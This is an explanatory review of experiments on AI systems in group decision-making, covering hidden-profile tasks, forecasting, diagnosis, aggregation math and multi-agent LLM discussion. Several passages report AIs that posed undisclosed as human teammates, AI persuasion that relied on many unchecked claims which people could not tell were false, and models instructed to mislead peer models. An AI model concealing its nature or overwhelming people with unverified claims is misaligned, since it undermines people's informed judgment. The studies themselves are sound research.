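An earlier experiment by researchers at Unanimous AI and Carnegie Mellon University, published in 2024, used a simpler agent called the Infobot, which answered questions from a stored set of baseball statistics but never volunteered information. Groups chose players for a fantasy team, which earns points from the players' real performances. The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making* reports that groups scored slightly higher with the Infobot, but the difference was not statistically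 significant. Members shared the talking more evenly with the Infobot (p = 0.039), and 85% of participants thought its information strengthened their decisions.

In both experiments, participants' impressions were more favourable than the scores. In surveys after the sessions, 77% of respondents believed their groups had made their smartest forecasts with Scout, although it made no measurable difference on half the questions.

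### An AI with all the facts, or only some

The Scout trial did not control what the baseball fans already knew, so it cannot show which of Scout's facts were new to a group or how the group weighed them. Zercher and colleagues controlled who knew what. They used the pilot-selection task from Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, and their AI member was Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5.

The participants, 215 students in 81 teams, memorised facts about four candidates and talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Some teams also had an AI, Alex, and typed questions to it on a laptop. They knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much. The candidates had the same balance of advantages and drawbacks as in the original task, and the best one was now called Gamma.

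Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people plus a version of Alex that had all 40 facts. The remaining 28 had two people plus Alex, which replaced the third member and had that member's 24 facts, including eight that nobody else had.

| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28.0%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 8 of 28 (28.6%) |
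| Common facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that took the AI's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed Alex more than doubled accuracy, but the partly informed one made no difference. Teams in the other two conditions did hardly better than picking one of the four candidates at random.

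A fully informed Alex could recommend Gamma, whom few people had favoured, and support the recommendation with a complete list of facts. Each fact had been memorised by at least one human member, so together the members could confirm the whole list. Asking Alex for it seems to have helped. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to give all its information, 18 chose Gamma, and the published totals imply that only one of the other six did. In the 22 teams, unlike the others, the right decision did not depend on whether someone had preferred Gamma from the start.

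This success is weak evidence that an AI can surface private information, because the experimenters had already put every member's private facts into Alex's instructions. The share of private facts mentioned rose to 79% partly because people could read them off a screen. A real committee rarely has an AI that already knows everything its members know, and if it did, it might not need the discussion. Whether the teams' results count as a gain also depends on how they compare with Alex's own choice. By design, Alex would have recommended Gamma on its own, while nine of the 28 teams chose someone else.

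The partly informed Alex is more like a real colleague. Its facts, like each person's, were true but misleading, so it recommended one of the wrong candidates. Teams asked for its advice more often than teams with the fully informed version did, expressed doubts about its answers more than twice as often, and discussed its private facts at length. But they mostly chose a candidate whom at least one of the two people had wanted beforehand. All eight teams that correctly chose Gamma included someone who had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

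### Why people doubt an AI's facts

Zercher and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of social validation, the confirmation from others that makes people trust a fact. In the videos, Alex's private facts surprised people more than a human teammate's did. Members discussed these facts a lot but couldn't confirm them, which the researchers think made them suspicious of everything Alex contributed. Participants also saw Alex more as a tool than as a teammate, even though the experimenters had introduced it as part of the team. They may therefore have taken an unfamiliar fact from Alex as a software error, but the same fact from a person as something they had not been told.

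The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary for businesses, presents it as a general rule that people trust AI information only if they can verify it against their own knowledge, which would be a problem for AI members generally.

The experiment does not establish a rule that broad. Unlike the fully informed Alex, the partly informed one had facts that nobody could confirm, and it also gave wrong advice. Teams were right to reject that advice, and they then had some reason to be wary of the facts behind it. They also had one fewer person. The difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and participants gave their ratings after the discussion.

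The two people in these teams could also have found Gamma without Alex. Zercher and colleagues describe Alex's private facts as necessary for solving the task properly, but their description of who held which facts gives the following totals.

| Facts pooled | Gamma: advantages and drawbacks | Each rival: advantages and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Both people | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
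| Both people and Alex | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 |

Two people who shared all their facts would have seen that Gamma was ahead even without Alex's. Alex's facts made the lead much larger, which should have helped people who remembered their own facts imperfectly. But most of these teams either failed to gather even the humans' facts or did not weigh them properly. Distrust of AI cannot fully explain this, since teams without any AI failed just as often.

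People can also trust an AI too much. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's predictions relied on them without taking in the information they contained. Their decisions achieved only about 30% of the value the available information could have provided. These people saw only a verdict, whereas the teams with the partly informed Alex also received a set of facts, which they used poorly.

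An AI member might therefore do better to post facts without making a recommendation. Schumann and colleagues designed Scout this way. Scout also named its sources, which can partly substitute for a colleague's confirmation of a fact. Alex's facts were about fictitious pilots, so group members could not check them against anything outside the experiment. A useful test would have an AI give groups the same unfamiliar fact with and without a source, and with and without a recommendation.

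### When people do not know that a member is an AI

If people discount facts because they come from an AI, an AI that passes for a person should have more influence. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into online groups of three in which up to two members were AIs, and did not tell them about the AIs until afterwards. Participants correctly identified an AI teammate only 31% of the time.

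Some groups ranked items by their usefulness after a crash landing in freezing wilderness. Each participant ranked the items alone, discussed the problem for ten minutes, and then ranked them alone again. The researchers compared both rankings with an expert's. They had instructed each AI to be supportive or contrarian but gave it no special facts, so it could contribute only the underlying model's existing knowledge.

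In two of the five arrangements with AI, people improved more than those in all-human groups. The gain was 0.88 standard deviations for two people with one contrarian AI, and 0.62 for one person with two supportive AIs. Both results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither two people with one supportive AI nor one person with two contrarian AIs improved significantly more than all-human groups. It is hard to see why a contrarian style should help only when there is one AI and a supportive style only when there are two.

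The exercise is also well known and dates from the 1980s, so the expert ranking may have been in the model's training text. If so, the experiment tested whether people accept good advice from a supposed stranger. Across the experiment's tasks, a single contrarian AI also made people feel less safe speaking up, and independent raters judged the discussion to be worse. As in Chiang and colleagues' work on devil's advocates, people did not find the discussion that improved accuracy the most comfortable.

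### Forecasts and diagnoses

An AI member's information helps only if people use it well, and people differ greatly in how they use it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 26 teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Fourteen of the teams could consult a language model. After the discussion, each person entered their own forecast.

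Ming scored the forecasts by their squared error, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores 4, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7. Ming sorted the people with AI into three types by how they had worked.

| How people worked | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
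| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The average for everyone with AI, weighted by the number of people, was about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 without it. The models on their own averaged 5.5, so most people with access to one did worse than the model. People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks they used it to reinforce their own reasoning when they should have used it to challenge that reasoning, much as members of human groups favour facts that support what they already prefer.

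Ming describes the study as a pilot, and the differences between types may not be caused by how people worked. She identified the types afterwards, and two of them contain only nine people. Those who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well anyway.

Ming also ran ten teams with a weaker model adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers, so it acted more like a facilitator. In these teams, people who would probably have copied an answer had an average error of 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that most of the advantage such people had in the other AI teams came from the AI's answers. The comparison is rough, however, because these ten teams were a separate pool and used a less capable model.

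Other forecasting research suggests a more positive average effect. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a preregistered experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment did not isolate the reason, so the improvement may have come from new facts, the assistant's own estimates, or people thinking longer about the question.

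Medical experiments mostly pair an AI with one doctor, so they don't test whether several people would accept a fact. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with AI, against 62.3% without it (p = 0.01). But the systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* found mixed evidence. In one trial it covers, 50 clinicians reasoned no better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources. In another, AI support improved judgments about strep throat, but the researchers had designed the AI's advice to be correct, so the trial could not show the effect of wrong advice.

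An AI can also improve a group's work without improving its choices. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Independent evaluators rated the work of individuals with AI as highly as that of pairs without it. AI also led research and marketing specialists to propose more balanced solutions. The benefit came mainly from better initial ideas rather than more accurate selection among them.

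## The case for keeping AI out of the discussion and combining separate judgments

An AI that improves every member's judgment can still make the group's answer worse. When people judge a question separately, their mistakes partly cancel out. One forecaster overestimates a company's losses, another underestimates them, and the average ends up closer to the truth than most individual guesses. If they all hear the same AI first, they will tend to share its mistakes, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes.

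People who can check what the AI tells them can reject its errors one at a time, which gives them some protection. On a hard-to-verify question, they may instead follow the most persuasive speaker, which may well be the AI. The alternative is for each person and the AI to answer separately, and to combine all the answers afterwards. The group can then use the AI's knowledge without letting the AI influence anyone's answer.

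### How shared errors can outweigh better judgment

Suppose n people make unbiased estimates of next year's losses, meaning that each person's errors average zero over many such questions. Each person's errors have variance s² (their average squared size), and any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The variance of the group's average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, divided by n²:

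[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The average of five judges' estimates therefore has an error variance of 20 if their errors are independent and each has a variance of 100. If an AI joins their discussion and lowers each person's error variance to 64 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the variance of the average becomes 64 × (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 38.4. That is almost double the original figure, even though each person has improved.

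Adding people would not fix this, because as n grows, the variance of the average falls only towards rs², which is 32 here. Even a million people who had all heard the AI would do only about as well as three independent people whose estimates had the original variance of 100.

This can happen even if no one is gullible. Suppose the AI is exactly as accurate as each person and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Someone who hears its estimate does best to average it with her own, which halves her variance from 100 to 50. If all five people do this, half of every estimate comes from the AI.

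| | Each person's error variance | Error variance of the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five people answer without AI | 100 | 20 |
| Each of the five splits the difference with the AI | 50 | 30 |
| Five people and the AI answer separately | 100 | 16.7 |

Each person gave the AI's estimate a weight of one half, which was best for her own estimate. The best weight for the group's estimate was one sixth, because the AI was one of six equally good judges.

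A sufficiently accurate AI would still help if it joined the discussion. In this example, if people gave its estimate the weight that made their own estimates most accurate, the group would do better than without AI once the AI's error variance fell below about 33. Combining separate estimates with the proper weights would do better still, but only because the model assumes that people exchange only numbers.

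The example also assumes that people's errors start out independent, which is unlikely if they went to the same schools and read the same news. The AI that lowered each person's variance to 64 and raised the correlation to 0.5 would have improved the group's average if the correlation had already been above 0.23. So an AI may do the most harm to groups whose members think independently, which are also the groups that gain the most from combining separate judgments.

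Experiments should score the group's combined answer as well as individual answers. Ming's forecasting pilot and the crash-survival exercise by Yan and colleagues scored each person's answer after the discussion. Those answers could become more accurate individually while their average became less accurate.

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

People's estimates can converge even when they never speak. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing about the others' answers, depending on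 the question. Their only reason to agree was that the others might know something.

After people saw one another's estimates, their own became much more similar. The accuracy of the group's combined estimate barely changed, and if anything improved slightly. People nevertheless became more confident, and the correct answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that helps explain this result. For any set of estimates,

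error of the average = average individual error − diversity,

where each term is a squared distance and diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average. If diversity falls sharply and the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. The students' own estimates did get closer to the truth, then, while the group as a whole gained almost nothing.

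The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence, since the combined estimate did not get worse. However, outsiders could learn less from the group's estimates. Twelve estimates spread widely around the truth show that the question is difficult, while twelve confident estimates close together on one side of it wrongly suggest that the group knows the answer. This is a serious loss for someone who cannot check the answer, because they have little else to go on.

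Combining separate judgments also requires care in choosing an average. A few students guessed enormous numbers, which pulled the ordinary average of the first estimates of the number of murders up to 838, when the true figure was 198. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, limiting the effect of huge guesses, was 174. Across the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in only 21% of cases, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. A group that cannot check its answer has to choose between these averages without seeing which is closer to the truth.

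The slight improvement under social influence may also have been luck. Most students guessed too low, and the inflated average that some of them saw happened to raise their guesses towards the truth. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a mathematical model of people adjusting their opinions to one another implies that whether social influence helps depends on how accurate and how varied the estimates are at the start.

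### Why an AI may have too much influence

The students in Zurich could not argue, and each had an equal say. But in a chat, an AI can write faster than anyone else and can always offer another reason.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI and human persuaders shifted people's opinions in one-to-one chats. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat about something else, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

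The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across all types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

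Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. These findings are the most worrying for a group facing a hard-to-verify question, because they suggest its members would not filter out the AI's mistakes.

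However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and, in one experiment, donations to charity. They did not measure whether people's judgments became more accurate, and there was no correct opinion on the policies. They also instructed the AI to persuade, and each participant faced it alone, whereas in a group someone else might know that a claim is false. If an AI is usually right, its persuasiveness could make people more accurate.

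The experiment also points to limiting how much the AI writes as a less drastic remedy than keeping it out. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built already had a word limit.

Word limits may not be enough, because an AI can direct a conversation without persuading anyone. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) describes two experiments in which contact with an AI changed how people later talked to one another. In one, 20 teams of three or four worked on a puzzle for 40 minutes while a voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed times. Half the teams heard useful hints, and the others heard misleading or irrelevant ones. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even though they generally distrusted it and 77% of participants did not see it as part of the team.

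Discussing the AI's topic leaves a group less time for other things, such as a fact that only one member knows. But Riedl and colleagues were studying language, attention and team cohesion, so their results do not show that the shift in attention led to worse answers. A good facilitator should also direct a group's attention, though there is a risk that a bad one can just as easily direct it to the wrong topics.

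In their other experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using a version of ChatGPT set to write either warmly or formally, then discussed the work with an interviewer, with no AI present. On average, each remark in the interview shared 3.00 words with what that person's chatbot had written and 2.79 with what the other version had written. The difference is tiny and concerns wording, not beliefs. Still, it suggests that keeping an AI out of a meeting does not make people's judgments fully independent if they all consulted the same chatbot beforehand.

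The group can also influence the AI. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions after reading the answers and reasoning of five other models. The researchers had instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the deciding models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. With five misleading peers, the accuracy of one model, Gemma3 12B, fell below 10%. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy more than shorter ones.

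These were mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o, and their peers were deliberately giving them false information. Human colleagues seldom all agree on a wrong answer, except in a hidden profile, where everyone can start out preferring the same wrong option and give true reasons for it. An AI that reads those reasons first may agree with the group. A group that wants an AI's independent opinion should therefore ask for it before showing the AI the discussion.

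### Combining answers that people and AIs give separately

The simplest way to combine separate answers is to take a vote, or an average if the answers are numbers. A weighted vote gives more weight to judges who are usually right or who are confident on this question. Suppose two answers seem equally likely at first and the judges err independently. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer she chooses by 9, and a judge who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 7/3. Two of the weaker judges who agree multiply the odds by about 5.4, and three by about 12.7, so the better judge should outweigh two of them but not three. Routing, a third method, gives each question to whichever judge, human or AI, seems more reliable on it.

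The strongest evidence that people and AIs can gain from combining separate judgments comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) used 2,133 written cases that physicians, each working alone, had already diagnosed on an online platform. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses.

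They then combined the lists with a weighted vote. A diagnosis earned full credit from a judge who ranked it first, half credit for second place, a third for third place, and so on. The researchers multiplied this credit by a weight based on the judge's accuracy on other cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 ranks appendicitis first and doesn't list a kidney stone, while a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks a kidney stone first and appendicitis third. Appendicitis scores 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4 and a kidney stone scores 1.2, so appendicitis ranks higher on the combined list.

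One physician and one model combined did better than either alone, and mixed groups outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a physician helped even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. Depending on the model, the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and the combined list of five physicians included it in 55% to 65%.

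It also helped that there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to scatter while correct ones accumulate votes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so mistakes accumulate votes just as easily as correct answers do.

Zöller and colleagues did not have physicians discuss the cases, so their results cannot show that separate judgments beat discussion. Nobody had private information to share either, because everyone read the same case description. The researchers regard the gains as an upper bound because an editorial board had selected the cases, perhaps for their educational value. The models are now old, and adding physicians improved the best model least, so a current model might gain less.

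In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of questions and found almost no benefit. They collected answers from more than 420 people recruited online and from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The questions tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts, and spotting deception. One of the two best routing rules used the human majority's answer only if the humans were confident enough and the AI was unsure enough. The researchers set these thresholds on one group of questions and tested the rule on 952 others.

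| How each question was answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority of the human raters | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |
| Perfect routing (inferred) | about 78% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone amounts to about four questions, which could easily be chance. Perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points, because the humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. That is about 29% of the AI's errors, not far below the share that a single physician caught in the medical cases. The two shares are not strictly comparable, since a physician received credit for listing the correct diagnosis anywhere. But they suggest that the raters could have corrected some of the AI's errors, even though they were far less accurate overall, and that the routing rule could not identify when to use their answers.

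The rule failed largely because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right. Both Zöller and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used questions with known answers to set their weights or thresholds. A group facing a hard-to-verify question has no answer key, so it must take its weights or thresholds from other questions and hope that the same judges are reliable on this one.

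Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when people see the AI's suggestions before answering. For the 122 questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed raters its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was correct, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The suggestions helped mainly by leading people to agree with the AI when it was right, and hardly helped them catch its mistakes, which is the problem the formula describes.

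Collecting answers separately makes disagreement visible, which is useful even when nobody can check which answer is right. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another physician only when the first physician and the AI disagree. If the first physician had seen the AI's answer before giving her own, many of those disagreements might have disappeared without anyone being more likely to be right.

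### What discussion can do that a vote cannot

The best reply to this case is that discussion sometimes improves the crowd's average. Navajas and colleagues had people debate general-knowledge questions face to face in small groups. They report in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) that combining the groups' agreed answers reduced the error, and that a small number of these answers did better than the separate judgments of a large crowd. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites evidence in its literature review that one minute of talk in a small group is enough to improve on separate judgments.

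The correlated-error formula explains part of this. People who talk to one another come to share errors, but separate groups do not, so errors still cancel when the groups' answers are combined. The formula cannot explain how a few groups beat a large crowd. Averaging the answers of a large enough crowd of independent judges removes almost all random error but none of the bias they share, such as a tendency to guess too low. The discussions presumably removed that bias, perhaps because someone explained why the usual guess was wrong. Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw only numbers, so they could not give one another such explanations.

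Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily judge whether the group's choice is correct. When they can't, a persuasive bad argument may spread as easily as a good one. Their design still suggests a compromise in which an organisation has several small groups discuss a question, puts an AI in only some of them, and combines the results. One AI's mistakes would then not reach everyone. Giving each group a different AI would help less than it seems, because Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

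Sharing confidence can help even two people. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues had pairs decide which of two brief displays contained a faint visual target. When the partners disagreed, a vote would have tied, so they talked and chose together. Pairs whose members were about equally good at the task did better than their better member. The researchers proposed that partners told each other how sure they were each time and followed the surer one.

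People could write down their confidence without talking and let someone else combine it, which weakens the finding as an objection to separate judgments. When one partner was much worse at the task, the pair did worse than its better member alone. In the researchers' model, this happens once the weaker partner's sensitivity falls below about 40% of the stronger one's. This is a risk for groups that include an AI, because people and AIs often differ widely in ability. An AI whose confidence does not track its accuracy would make the problem worse.

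Hidden profiles are a more serious problem for separate judgments. In the earlier example with options A and B, everyone votes separately for B, the worse option, so giving confident members extra weight or asking only the most reliable member does not change the result. An AI's separate vote could help only if the AI already knew some of A's merits, and even then the three people would outvote it unless its vote had a large weight. The formula assumes unbiased judges, but here the facts they all share push everyone toward B before anybody speaks, so keeping people apart does not make their errors cancel.

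The group cannot detect this from the votes, because three separate votes for B would look the same if B were the better option. The advice to seek another opinion when judges disagree does not help either, because the judges all agree.

If people separately wrote down their facts and not only their votes, they could solve the problem without influencing one another. Merging the three lists would show that A is better, but only if members who prefer B write down the merits of A that they alone know.

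## Whether an AI can draw out what only one person knows

A fact that only one member knows can help a group only if she states it, whether the members talk or write lists. In Stasser and Titus's formula, every member has the same probability p of stating any fact she knows. In practice, people keep quiet for different reasons, and an AI that helps with one may not help with another.

### Why a fact stays private

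Suppose a bank's committee is forecasting whether a company will default, and one member knows that the company's finance director has just resigned. She may say nothing because two colleagues do all the talking, or because she thinks the resignation is irrelevant or that everyone has heard about it. She may also have recommended the company's loan last year and would rather the committee did not hear about its troubles. If she instead has only an impression, from several meetings, that the managers have become evasive, she may find it hard to put into words.

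Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, treat concealing information as strategic. It need not be selfish, since people with less power may stay quiet or agree with the majority to avoid conflict, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*.

| Why the fact stays private | What an AI could do | Tests so far |
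|---|---|---|
| Its holder has not spoken | Invite her to contribute | Groups of people and groups of AI models |
| She does not see that it matters | Say that members know different things, and ask for facts nobody has mentioned | Mostly groups of AI models |
| She cannot easily put it into words | Ask for examples and comparisons | Standard hidden-profile tasks cannot test this, because they supply the facts in words |
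| She has a motive to withhold it | Pass on her point without her name | A relay for junior members of groups |

In studies of people, the evidence that an AI can draw out information is strongest for members who have not spoken. In the Microsoft experiment, an AI facilitator got more members to contribute, and in Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, the shared facilitator drew out more private facts about the best candidate. An invitation to speak helps less when a member does not know which of her facts the group needs. Most of the research on that problem uses groups made up entirely of AI models.

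### How AI models fail to share what they know

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. Each agent is a copy of a language model that receives its own facts and exchanges messages with other copies.

In one task, four village leaders must evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by road. They all know that the two towns are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one private fact:

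- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. The leader who knows where the truck was heading has no reason to think the destination matters until she hears about the fire. No agent can work out on its own that such a fact is important, and the instructions do not state that the agents have different facts.

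Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time on average after discussing facts that were spread among them, while single agents that had all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, against 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

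OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if single GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with partial facts. This guarantees a large gap in accuracy between full and partial information before discussion, but it does not determine how much of that gap discussion will close.

They also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers. The last column of the table shows how far discussion moved each kind of group from its starting accuracy towards the full-information benchmark.

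| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Gap closed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

The people were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but they gained more from talking to one another. Discussion helped both kinds of group, though both still left much of the available information unused.

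### Agents use facts but do not ask for them

Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents were failing to state their facts or to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they attached everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller Google model. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them.

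A separate agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped less, raising GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3%. A summary can only repeat what someone has already said, although for Gemini a list of the known facts may have made it easier to identify what was missing.

In the transcripts, agents in the more successful groups remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. Agents in the less successful groups agreed on an answer before they had shared their private facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents do not consider what others might know but have not mentioned.

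Changing the instructions helped only partly. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 agents reached 20% to 24% accuracy when told to be cooperative and 22% when told to reason step by step. Telling them that each might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still far below the 73.3% they reached with all the facts. The standard instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have made it harder to share everything.

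Instructing one agent in a group of four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Arguing against the group's favoured answer can prompt agents to look for more facts, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing them.

Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues think long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the estimates are too uncertain for a fall of this size to establish that.

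Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion. It improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and 0.6 in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had different tasks, and there were only five tasks for each group size above four. The template for generating tasks also makes every private fact necessary. If each private fact has an 80% chance of coming up, the chance that they all come up is 0.8³, or 0.51, in a group of three and 0.8⁷, or 0.21, in a group of seven. The larger groups may have gained less because they needed more facts, rather than because their members communicated less well.

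### What helped the AI groups

Of the fixes Li and colleagues tested, a simple discussion protocol worked best. The agents are not told that their information differs. In each of two opening rounds, every agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

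| Model | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks | With the protocol, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the starting scores are surprisingly low. On the full benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% with ordinary discussion and Flash-Lite 39.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% across the 58 tasks with four agents. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were chosen at random, so either the sample must have been unusually hard or the test differed in some other way. Even compared with these higher scores, the protocol appears to help all three models.

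Its success also depends on the agents having few facts to share. The evacuation task contains only 11 facts, seven common and four private, so four agents who each state up to four facts in the opening rounds can cover them all if they avoid repetition. A real committee knows far more, and a quota of two facts per turn would leave most of what it knows unsaid. Asking for a reason against the favourite may therefore be the more useful part to borrow, since the private facts in a hidden profile are the ones that count against the favourite.

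*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rounds with a controller that selects the next step in the discussion. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each answer. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence and the length of the discussion. It also flags premature agreement when the average probability for one answer passes 70% early on and the latest message has added little evidence.

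It then chooses one of four requests:

- challenge the leading answer
- explain a disagreement
- supply a new fact
- contribute after having said little

The first two kinds of request go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the others go to the agent that has spoken least. The controller contributes no facts or answers of its own, so it is an AI facilitator for a group of AIs.

The simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 84.3% on HiddenBench across 15 models. Agents that took turns in a fixed order scored 28.5%, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them scored 73.1%. Babu and colleagues also tested removing one kind of request at a time. Accuracy fell most when they removed requests to agents that had said little. Requests for new facts were also important, while requests to explain disagreements mattered least.

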